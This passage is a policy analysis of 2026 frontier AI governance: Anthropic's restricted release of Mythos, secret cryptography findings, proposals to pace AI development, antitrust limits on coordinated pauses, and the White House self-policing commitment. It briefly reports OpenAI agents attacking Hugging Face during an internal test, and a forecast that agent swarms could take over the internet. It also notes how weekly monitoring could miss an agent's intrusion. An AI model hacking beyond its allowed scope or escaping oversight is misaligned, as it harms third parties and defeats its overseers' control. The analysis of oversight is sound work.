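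AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on short security exercises and a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In April, AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, Quinn reported for the technology site Digit. Later versions have made that uncertainty less reassuring. Mythos Preview finished 29% of the tasks on one benchmark of complete simulated operations, and its current successor, Mythos 5.2, finishes 76%, assuming the tasks are still comparable.

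The charge of hype therefore fails on the most important point, the model's ability to exploit flaws. A large advance in exploitation is dangerous even without one in discovery, because many organisations take weeks to repair known flaws. The charge is stronger against Anthropic's publicity, which emphasised the thousands of unknown flaws the model had found, because Epoch AI could not confirm a large advance in discovery.

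Exclusivity can advertise a product, so the warning may also have made Anthropic money. The company's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026, when its strongest model was off general sale for most of the time. Other models must have earned most of that revenue, so the growth shows that Anthropic could afford to wait, but not that waiting brought in customers. Officials who took the danger seriously also hurt the company's business by opposing its expansion in April and keeping its best product off the market for nearly three weeks in June.

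### Who should decide?

One argument for letting the developer decide is that it knows what the model can do before anyone else does. In early April a regulator would have had to obtain the model, test it and consult others before choosing a single recipient, while known flaws went unrepaired. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, so defenders needed that time to make repairs. Withholding a model is also easier to reverse than releasing one. Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised Anthropic for briefing the government and working with key companies to repair flaws, and called the process "public-spirited". In September OpenAI similarly said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets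 cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Critics mostly accept that somebody had to restrict the model. They object that a private firm decided which companies and countries got a security advantage, and that those it left out had nowhere to appeal. The European Central Bank learned that Mythos had found flaws in financial software used across the eurozone, yet European agencies could not see the findings. The Next Web points out that they could not check or repair their own systems while they were excluded. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, as AISI estimated in the summer, Europe lost between a quarter and nearly half of its time to prepare in the eight weeks before ENISA was admitted.

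CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complained that an EU which must ask permission to examine such a threat is "not shaping the ecosystem but queuing for it". It added that the shutdown of Fable 5 showed that Washington could remove even the chance of access overnight. The EU did eventually get access, and pressure from finance ministers and the Commission seems to have helped. But a water company in a small country can't pressure Anthropic the way the Bundesbank can.

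CEPA, a Washington think tank, puts much of the blame on Europe, arguing that excluding the EU was rational given Europe's shortage of AI expertise, Washington's distrust of its allies and the EU's own rules. Under the AI Act, a developer's duties begin when it places a model on the European market, and a model that can hack by itself would attract strict scrutiny. There is no evidence that Anthropic left Europe out for this reason. If a developer did exclude a region because of its rules, that would strengthen the critics' case, because the developer could punish a government for regulating by withholding the means of defence.

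Governments would not necessarily decide better. In June, American officials cut off every foreign user of Fable 5 with a letter that gave no technical reasons, and Europeans had no more say in that decision than in Anthropic's original list.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In December, Anthropic kept a discovery secret rather than a model. It had been fairly open about its work in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes attacks on a new digital signature scheme and on a cut-down version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. At the end of November, the company also published theoretical weaknesses in two "post-quantum" algorithms, a newer type designed to withstand quantum computers.

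The discovery that became public in December concerned algorithms already in use, and far fewer people were allowed to know about it:

| When (2026) | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | The NSA and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | AI companies were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption |
| By 2 December | Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites | Enough for its chief executive to call it "a big deal" |
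| 2 December | The public, from three US agencies | AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use |
| By 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, through classified channels | Enough to confirm that the discovery was new and valid |
| 5 December | The public, from Anthropic and OpenAI | The two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics |

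The first row comes from *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), which does not name its sources. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether all three did.

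The first public announcements left much unexplained. The three agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but on the same day the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies supported the move without giving a reason. Cloudflare's chief executive advised organisations in a post to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two methods that protect web traffic and card payments, could be at risk (quoted in Ma, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, 2026).

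Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American post-quantum standards. They also said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, notes that nobody had said whether the flaws weaken the algorithms or break them, and that speculation grew increasingly dire without that information.

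Keeping the methods secret is easy to defend, since publishing them might help attackers before anyone could respond. The secrecy also did less harm than exclusion from Glasswing, because everyone learned that the remedy is to switch to the new standards. But the companies had a head start on the switch. Both plan to finish it in the first half of 2027, whereas Britain's timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the British agency has not changed that date but insists it is not optional.

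VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime" and mostly approves. If his report is right, companies no longer make these decisions alone, but the people affected still can't see or challenge them.

### What a public procedure would need

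Anthropic itself has asked for a law. In its June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The procedure would need a trigger, such as a set level of hacking ability, at which a developer must notify a public authority and hand over the model for testing. The developer could still restrict the model at once and share it with a first group of defenders, so the procedure would not delay them. The authority would then confirm or change that group within a couple of weeks. Developers often have commercial ties to the organisations best placed to use a model, and the authority would have to ask about those ties.

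Organisations outside the first group would need published criteria, a way to apply, reasons for a refusal and a quick review by someone other than the developer. Anthropic has since built part of this. Security teams can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but Anthropic runs the programme itself. The law should also treat access to a model's findings separately from access to the model. A hospital with no good reason to run Mythos still needs to know about a vulnerability in its software, and so does a foreign agency responsible for that hospital.

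Each restriction would need an expiry date, because withholding a model achieves little once equally capable ones are freely available. If the reasons have to stay secret, as they did in December, a court or a legislative committee with security clearance could examine them at the time, and the authority could publish them later.

The hardest part may be finding someone to run it. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the top models. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it has reasons to want some weaknesses kept secret. A civilian body would have to test the models alongside it, with enough computing power and access to classified information to challenge the NSA's findings.

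## The 2026 call to slow frontier AI and the antitrust dispute

In April, Anthropic decided on its own to hold back Mythos Preview. By the summer, many people in the industry wanted a way to slow all frontier development, which no company can do alone. But competitors can't simply agree to slow down, because American antitrust law normally forbids them to agree to produce less.

### What the letter and the essays proposed

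*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published in July, asked only that the US government back international work on technical and institutional ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. The letter sought the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the total later reached 1,386. Signatories include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

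On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons: AI had greatly sped up the building of new AI since roughly the summer, and OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be an internal hacking test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that some security experts call this forecast far-fetched.

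Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Frontier companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

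The heads of three competitors endorsed the essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but thought the details needed work. Berkowitz wrote that it was still unclear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

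On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. He also announced several steps that Anthropic would take by itself, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*, a newsletter post. Together the two essays contain these measures:

| Measure | What it holds back | Whom it binds | For how long | Who enforces it |
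|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed limits (September) | the rate of capability gains | frontier companies in democracies | not stated | companies, with government support |
| Speed limit (proposed law) | use of a significantly more capable model to improve the next one | companies at or near the frontier | 60 to 90 days | government |
| Thresholds (proposed law) | training or use of models whose safety has not kept up | companies at or near the frontier | until safety catches up | government or licensed testers |
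| Waiting period | use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | Anthropic | 14 days | Anthropic |
| Training delay | pre-training of the next model | Anthropic | at least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Release pause | general release of new frontier models | Anthropic | until its safeguards against misuse improve | Anthropic |

A waiting period delays a developer by less than its full length, because research continues with the older model. If research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *W* days sets research back by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. A 90-day wait is therefore a 45-day delay if the new model doubles the speed of research, and an 18-day delay if it increases the speed by a quarter. In the same two cases, Anthropic's own 14-day wait would delay it by seven days and about three days. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about Anthropic's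 offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had compared the race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei has offered to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

The rule's design does make sense, because it is most burdensome when a new model would speed up research most, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest.

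Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. He puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, yet he hoped that slowing down might give safety research "an extra year or two". On his figures, the democracies can't gain that much time alone. Either China has to slow down too, or the lead has to grow, and Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports. His plan would therefore slow the leading companies and also hold back their strongest challengers. There is a national security argument for doing both, but competitors may understandably first notice that the plan holds back challengers.

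### When the lead grows and when it shrinks

A slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up, according to critics cited by Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. Whether it would depends on how long each company has to wait. Suppose the lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's present level, and both normally progress at the same speed. Then:

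*new lead = old lead + follower's delay − leader's delay*

The table uses invented delays and starts from a four-month lead, about the average that Epoch AI found for open-weight models in early 2026.

| Version | Leader's delay | Follower's delay | New lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leaders pause | 3 months | none | 1 month |
| Everyone pauses | 3 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| Threshold, follower passes the safety tests more slowly | 3 months | 5 months | 6 months |
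| Threshold, follower passes them faster | 3 months | 1 month | 2 months |

If only the leaders pause, their lead shrinks, and a pause longer than four months would put a follower ahead. Followers might gain less than this, however, because they rely partly on the leaders' discoveries and on distilling the leaders' models. If the leaders stopped releasing models but kept improving them privately, only their public lead would shrink.

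If everyone pauses, the technical lead stays the same but the leaders' commercial position improves. The best model at a given price usually stays the best for only a few months, so a three-month freeze might double that time. Meanwhile, a challenger whose funding depends on investors' hopes for its next model would have nothing new to show them.

The leaders would also come out of a pause with more hardware, unless the pause covered hardware too. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept adding compute at the rates in Epoch AI's illustration, their combined share of the world's stock of compute would rise from 20% to 23% over a six-month freeze. This modest gain would add to their existing lead and help them widen it afterwards.

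A capability threshold can favor either the leading developer or its followers. The leader reaches it first and has to wait, so the followers narrow the gap until they reach the threshold too. After that, the lead depends on who satisfies the testers sooner. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, having already moved dozens, and a small developer can't match that. An open-weight developer might never pass if the testers insisted on being able to withdraw a model.

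The speed limit burdens followers less because Anthropic's version covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company that merely matches an existing model doesn't have to wait. If the law used the same trigger, only the leader would lose some weeks with each new generation. The objection that a slowdown entrenches incumbents is therefore weak against the speed limit and much stronger against thresholds and mandatory testing, unless smaller companies get help with the tests.

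None of this would bind Chinese developers. If only the American companies slowed down, the leaders would be pausing alone, and the export controls are meant to stop Chinese companies from using that time to catch up.

### Gomez, Sacks and Karpf

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, responded to Amodei's essay in a blog post. According to Mills, Gomez argued that the calls look like a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let dominant labs "define the rules and safety standards" for the industry. Mills also cites an analyst who told the Associated Press that the top companies are using safety to build "a wall or a moat".

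OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning a standards body that would begin work by early 2027. This plan supports Gomez's complaint more strongly than anything in the speed limit does. If the three leaders write the tests and a government later adopts them, Cohere will have to pass tests written by its competitors. Companies often have the best technical knowledge for this work, which is a good reason to consult them but doesn't justify giving them a vote on the result.

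Amodei had already answered the general charge in August, when he said Anthropic deliberately proposes rules that would slow frontier companies down (Fortune, 2026). The legal and security publication Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to reduce the burden on smaller developers who are not at the frontier.

The November outline partly supports his view. It would not apply to companies away from the frontier. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits. An incumbent that wanted a comfortable law would ask for limits on stricter state laws and for protection from lawsuits if it complied, much as OpenAI sought protection from state rules in 2025.

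David Sacks, who formerly ran AI policy in the Trump White House, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Sacks wants product liability, rather than an approval regime, to discipline AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability makes a company pay for harm afterwards without requiring permission beforehand, so it creates no licence that could shield incumbents from competition. The EU's strict liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026.

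Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability. The case for both is that liability works only when the company can pay. A developer that causes a trillion dollars of damage would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, so it has less reason to be careful than it would if it had to pay for all the damage.

Sacks's dare was a fair test, and Anthropic went some way towards passing it in November by announcing a six-week delay. That is a real disadvantage when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have been alarmed. They may have expected competitors to follow, or thought the delay too short to matter, but one morning's trading isn't enough to determine which.

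In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when it called for a slowdown. He adds in an accompanying newsletter that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share sale. Karpf's best point is that bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compared the evaluators, have an effect because the state can impose serious penalties. Without that threat, an evaluator depends on the company's good will.

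The November outline answers this on paper, because its testers could block both releases and internal training. Congress would have to pass it first.

### Why rivals may not agree to make less

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". If every baker in a town agrees to bake fewer loaves, bread becomes more expensive and the bakers earn more for less work. Courts therefore treat agreements to limit output like price-fixing. Both are illegal *per se*, which means a court will not consider the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

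A coordinated pause closely resembles a limit on output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says the legal risk depends on how companies arrange it. A company that pauses by itself is fairly safe because it has made no agreement with anyone. A formal pact between companies is the most legally risky option. Alternatively, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test the models and trigger the pauses. This would be easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test could still stop another company's work.

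Felstead also points out that a pause works only if companies make commitments, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating, all of which are evidence in court of an agreement between competitors.

Good intentions may not help, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings less safe. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to arguments about catastrophic risks, since they fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company that loses pays triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to, so a cautious company lawyer might well advise against taking the risk.

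There are good grounds for this suspicion. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme, which was supposed to reduce exhaust pollution, to delay the equipment that would do so. The carmakers settled the case without admitting guilt.

The bakers are an imperfect comparison because AI companies that slow their research would not necessarily sell less. If they stopped training for three months, they could use the idle chips to answer more customers' questions. The pause would still restrain competition, because customers would lose the better model they would otherwise have had.

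### The waiver, the bill and the lawsuit

Amodei asked the US government either to mediate between the companies or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The waiver he requested would let the companies talk but not agree on a slowdown. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they too think there is a way to structure safety talks until Washington shows more leadership.

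Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced a bill in July, two months before the essay. Their Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would let AI developers share information about threats without breaking antitrust law. Its sponsors say price-fixing would remain illegal. Mills describes the bill as a response to distillation and other national security threats.

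The bill would not cover an agreement to slow down, but it would help the leading companies act together against distillation, one of the cheaper ways for a follower to catch up. Sharing the signs of a large extraction campaign is useful for security, and companies in other industries exchange similar warnings about hackers. But for anyone worried about incumbents, this modest bill probably deserves more scrutiny than a slowdown agreement.

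Felstead opposes a general exemption from antitrust law for AI companies but thinks clearer guidance from regulators would help. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into collaboration among competitors, and he suggests that any new guidelines should explain when the agencies would judge a pause by the rule of reason. Regulators can revise guidance more easily than Congress can repeal an exemption, and companies would remain answerable in court. But guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, and some have already sued.

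On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's remarks about a waiver. Vanderpool adds that the plaintiffs trace the alleged agreement to the July letter, which refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

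No ruling has been reported yet, and courts usually take months to decide whether such a case can go forward. On the public evidence, the case looks weak. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with an essay, which is different from agreeing with one another to hold back a product. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest a real agreement, not just similar behaviour. The letter was a request to the government, and petitioning the government is generally lawful even when competitors do it together. The subscribers would also have to show what they lost. Private messages that set dates or limits would make the case much stronger, and the plaintiffs could look for them if the case survives the early stages.

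The lawsuit also complicates the claim that affected groups have no way to intervene. These subscribers can sue, which could be expensive for the companies. But they are suing as paying customers, and they are arguing against caution.

### Keeping safety talks from becoming a cartel

Companies can share much of what they know about safety without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources among the forms of cooperation that could reduce catastrophic risks. Companies could limit their discussions to incidents, vulnerabilities, test methods and ways to stop dangerous misuse. They would not discuss prices, customers or chip purchases, and they would discuss release dates only if a public official had asked about them.

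The US Defense Production Act already provides something close to the right procedure. It lets competitors make voluntary agreements for national defence and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. Officials have to sponsor the agreement, and antitrust enforcers can attend the meetings and inspect the records. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used these powers in 2020 to let rival suppliers of medical equipment coordinate during the pandemic.

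A similar arrangement for AI should publish its minutes, delaying any that describe a vulnerability attackers could use. It should also include smaller and open-weight developers in its meetings. Cohere might still dislike the outcome, but it would know who had proposed what. Minutes do little to protect against executives who reach agreements privately, so the official attending the meetings also needs the power to demand messages and documents.

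An agreement on pace is different, because it restrains competition even if the companies document their meetings well. They shouldn't set the pace among themselves. If Congress required a limit on pace, each company would be obeying the law and wouldn't need a pact with its rivals. That makes Amodei's November outline sounder than the second step of his September plan, in which the companies would coordinate the limits. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, though also the least likely in the near term.

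A law can still benefit the companies it restricts, so a public authority should decide when a slowdown begins and ends, give its reasons, and let excluded developers challenge them. The authority could also monitor prices, since cartels exist to raise them. If the leading companies' prices rose during a slowdown while their chips sat idle, the authority would have good reason to doubt that safety was their only motive.

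## The White House commitment of September 2026: developers police themselves

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei called for a slowdown, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It leaves each company to control its own models, hire its own auditor and report to its own board. Earlier that day, Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI development. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that after the signing he told reporters the companies "understand that they have to self-police".

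The six signatories were Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Together they run the five American developers with the most computing power and the company that designs most of the industry's chips. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the White House lunch but did not sign.

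### Four layers of control

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, which asks each company for four layers of controls and audits:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and use. The controls cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter technical systems in unintended ways.
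2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

Banks have long organised risk management in a similar way, because the people who build a control are poor judges of whether it works. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies already did some of this or had promised to.

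The main weakness is that the auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company intends to review its agents' activity once a week. An agent breaks into a stranger's server on Monday, and the company finds out on Friday. The control has operated as intended, so the auditor can give the company a clean report. The four layers don't specify how often a company should look, how much risk is acceptable or when it should stop training.

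Zuckerberg told reporters that auditors would report to company boards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. Görgen (2026) points out in a critical commentary, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, that no public authority receives the audit reports. A bank's audit committee also meets in private, but government examiners can enter the bank and read its files.

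The second layer depends on executives listening to staff. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. The fourth layer is useful here because a board committee might have acted on those concerns if they had reached it.

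### What happens if a company breaks its word

Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break it, but Görgen notes that he didn't say what they would be. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices.

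That omission matters because the commission has some power to enforce voluntary promises. It can act against a company that misleads consumers about its own practices, and it has done so when firms broke their published privacy policies. California's Attorney General could also sue a signatory that ignored the four layers, if the company had written them into the safety framework that SB 53 obliges it to follow.

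Trump also said he would name someone within days to oversee the commitment, and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the industry. By early December, the White House did not appear to have announced either. The commitment allows for turning its four steps into law "over time", and Zuckerberg called it a start.

LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had agreed to ten Dumfries House Principles. Four of the five had already signed the White House commitment. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit, drafted the principles after King Charles III invited the companies to a meeting in Scotland.

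### A standards body without a regulator behind it

If the White House text doesn't define good controls, the industry may. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through Google DeepMind, are planning the standards body that Aidan Gomez of Cohere objects to. The original idea gave the government a larger role. Lawfare recounts that all three companies published frameworks for federal AI governance in June, and that Demis Hassabis followed in July with an essay proposing an American standards body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that under his plan, independent technical experts would review models, the industry would pay, and the federal government would oversee the arrangement.

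Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by brokerage firms. It writes rules for them, inspects them, and can discipline or expel them. The Cato Institute (2026) explains that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and keeps authority over major decisions. American law also requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so expulsion more or less puts a firm out of business.

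His fellow chief executives wanted government involvement too. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power to block a release from its first day. Altman wanted a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies.

By late September the three companies were planning to launch the body without government oversight and hoped to do so by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

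According to 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed the public-private regulator that the White House was considering. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. So the three companies aren't solely to blame for the lack of a regulator.

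The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The planners haven't settled whether it should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some planners doubt it has the resources to do all of it. The planners have discussed well-known outsiders to lead the authority, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, but haven't approached everyone on the list. Nobody has set out what the authority could do to a company that ignored its standards.

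The standards body would also write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. They would have less work at first, but may have no say in what the standards require. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel".

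If both arrangements go ahead as described, the largest developers will write the standards, certify the auditors, choose which one to hire and receive its report. American accountants worked under a similar system until 2002. After the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, Congress created a separate board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

### How markets are supposed to make developers careful

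Companies have reasons to be careful even when nobody can enforce their promises. A developer that causes harm may lose customers, pay more for capital or find that nobody will insure it. Each of these pressures depends on somebody who knows about the risk and stands to lose from it:

| Source of pressure | What it can do | What the people involved must know | Whose loss it responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
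| Reputation | drive away customers, staff and political friends | that harm occurred and who caused it | the company's, if enough people care |
| Customers | switch to a competitor | how safe the product is compared with others | their own |
| Investors | sell shares or charge more for capital | how much an accident would reduce profits | their own |
| Insurers | raise premiums, set conditions or refuse cover | how often claims arise and how large they are | their own, on claims the policy covers |
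| Auditors | refuse to give a clean report | what the company promised and what it does | their client's, and their own if they are sued |
| Boards | stop a project or replace executives | what managers and auditors tell them | the company's and its shareholders' |

These pressures work best when the victim is also the customer. If a coding agent deletes a client's files, the client notices, complains and may switch to a competitor. Large clients can demand guarantees before they sign, and a few of their accounts can be worth more to a developer than any fine under SB 53.

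Insurers could be the strictest private inspectors, since they pay when an accident happens. But frontier AI is harder for them to price than house fires, because a model that is a few months old has almost no claims history. Liability insurance also covers only what the developer would legally owe, so insurers have no financial reason to prevent injuries for which the victim has no legal claim.

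Directors have a legal duty to watch for serious risks, but they owe it mainly to the company and its shareholders. Blue Bell Creameries, an American ice cream maker, sold contaminated products in 2015, and three people died. A shareholder sued the directors, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the board appeared to have had no system for monitoring food safety. Any money recovered in such a suit goes to the company, so the people who fell ill had to bring their own claims.

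Anthropic and OpenAI are partial exceptions because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also consider people materially affected by the company's conduct. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not the people affected, can sue to enforce that duty.

The gap appears when harm falls on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. The accident would cost the developer $200 million in lost business and repairs, and cost outsiders $2 billion.

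| | Loss in an accident | Expected saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | $200 million | $2 million |
| Outsiders | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Everyone | $2.2 billion | $22 million |

The precaution would save everyone together more than twice its cost, but a developer that counts only its own losses won't buy it. Better-informed investors wouldn't change this, because they would see that the precaution saves them $2 million and costs them $10 million. Legal liability can change the decision. If courts make the developer pay a share *s* of outsiders' losses, the precaution saves it $2 million + *s* × $20 million, which covers the cost once *s* reaches 40%. To recover that much, victims would need to know who harmed them and be able to prove it.

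Duball reports that plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face hack accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If the plaintiffs win, insurers and investors will have a new reason to ask developers how they contain their agents.

Damage to a developer's reputation is the only pressure that an outsider's loss can create without a lawsuit. That pressure is unreliable because it depends on journalists or researchers discovering what happened and on enough people caring. A famous company that hacks another famous company gets a lot of attention, but a small clinic that is hacked may never find out whose model was involved.

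### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale shows how much a company will disclose when the law requires it. According to Görgen, about 80 of its 261 pages were risk factors. These included catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, even though the document was meant to support a valuation above $2 trillion.

Duball quotes two warnings of a more ordinary kind, which Reuters had reported. Anthropic said it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, partly because it is unclear which laws apply. It also said its products' ability to act autonomously could increase the potential for harm through errors, misalignment or security exploits.

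American securities law requires such disclosure so that investors can decide what the shares are worth. Buyers can sue if a prospectus misstates or omits something important, so the company has a strong incentive to list every danger its lawyers can think of. The list also protects the company, because shareholders who lose money on a risk the prospectus described will find it hard to claim they were deceived.

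A prospectus is public, so legislators, journalists and potential victims can read it too, and the warnings in this one are more specific than anything in the White House commitment. But the legal test for disclosing a risk is whether it matters to the investment. A risk of serious harm to strangers but little harm to Anthropic might not meet that test. And someone whose records an AI agent steals can't sue over an incomplete prospectus unless they also bought shares.

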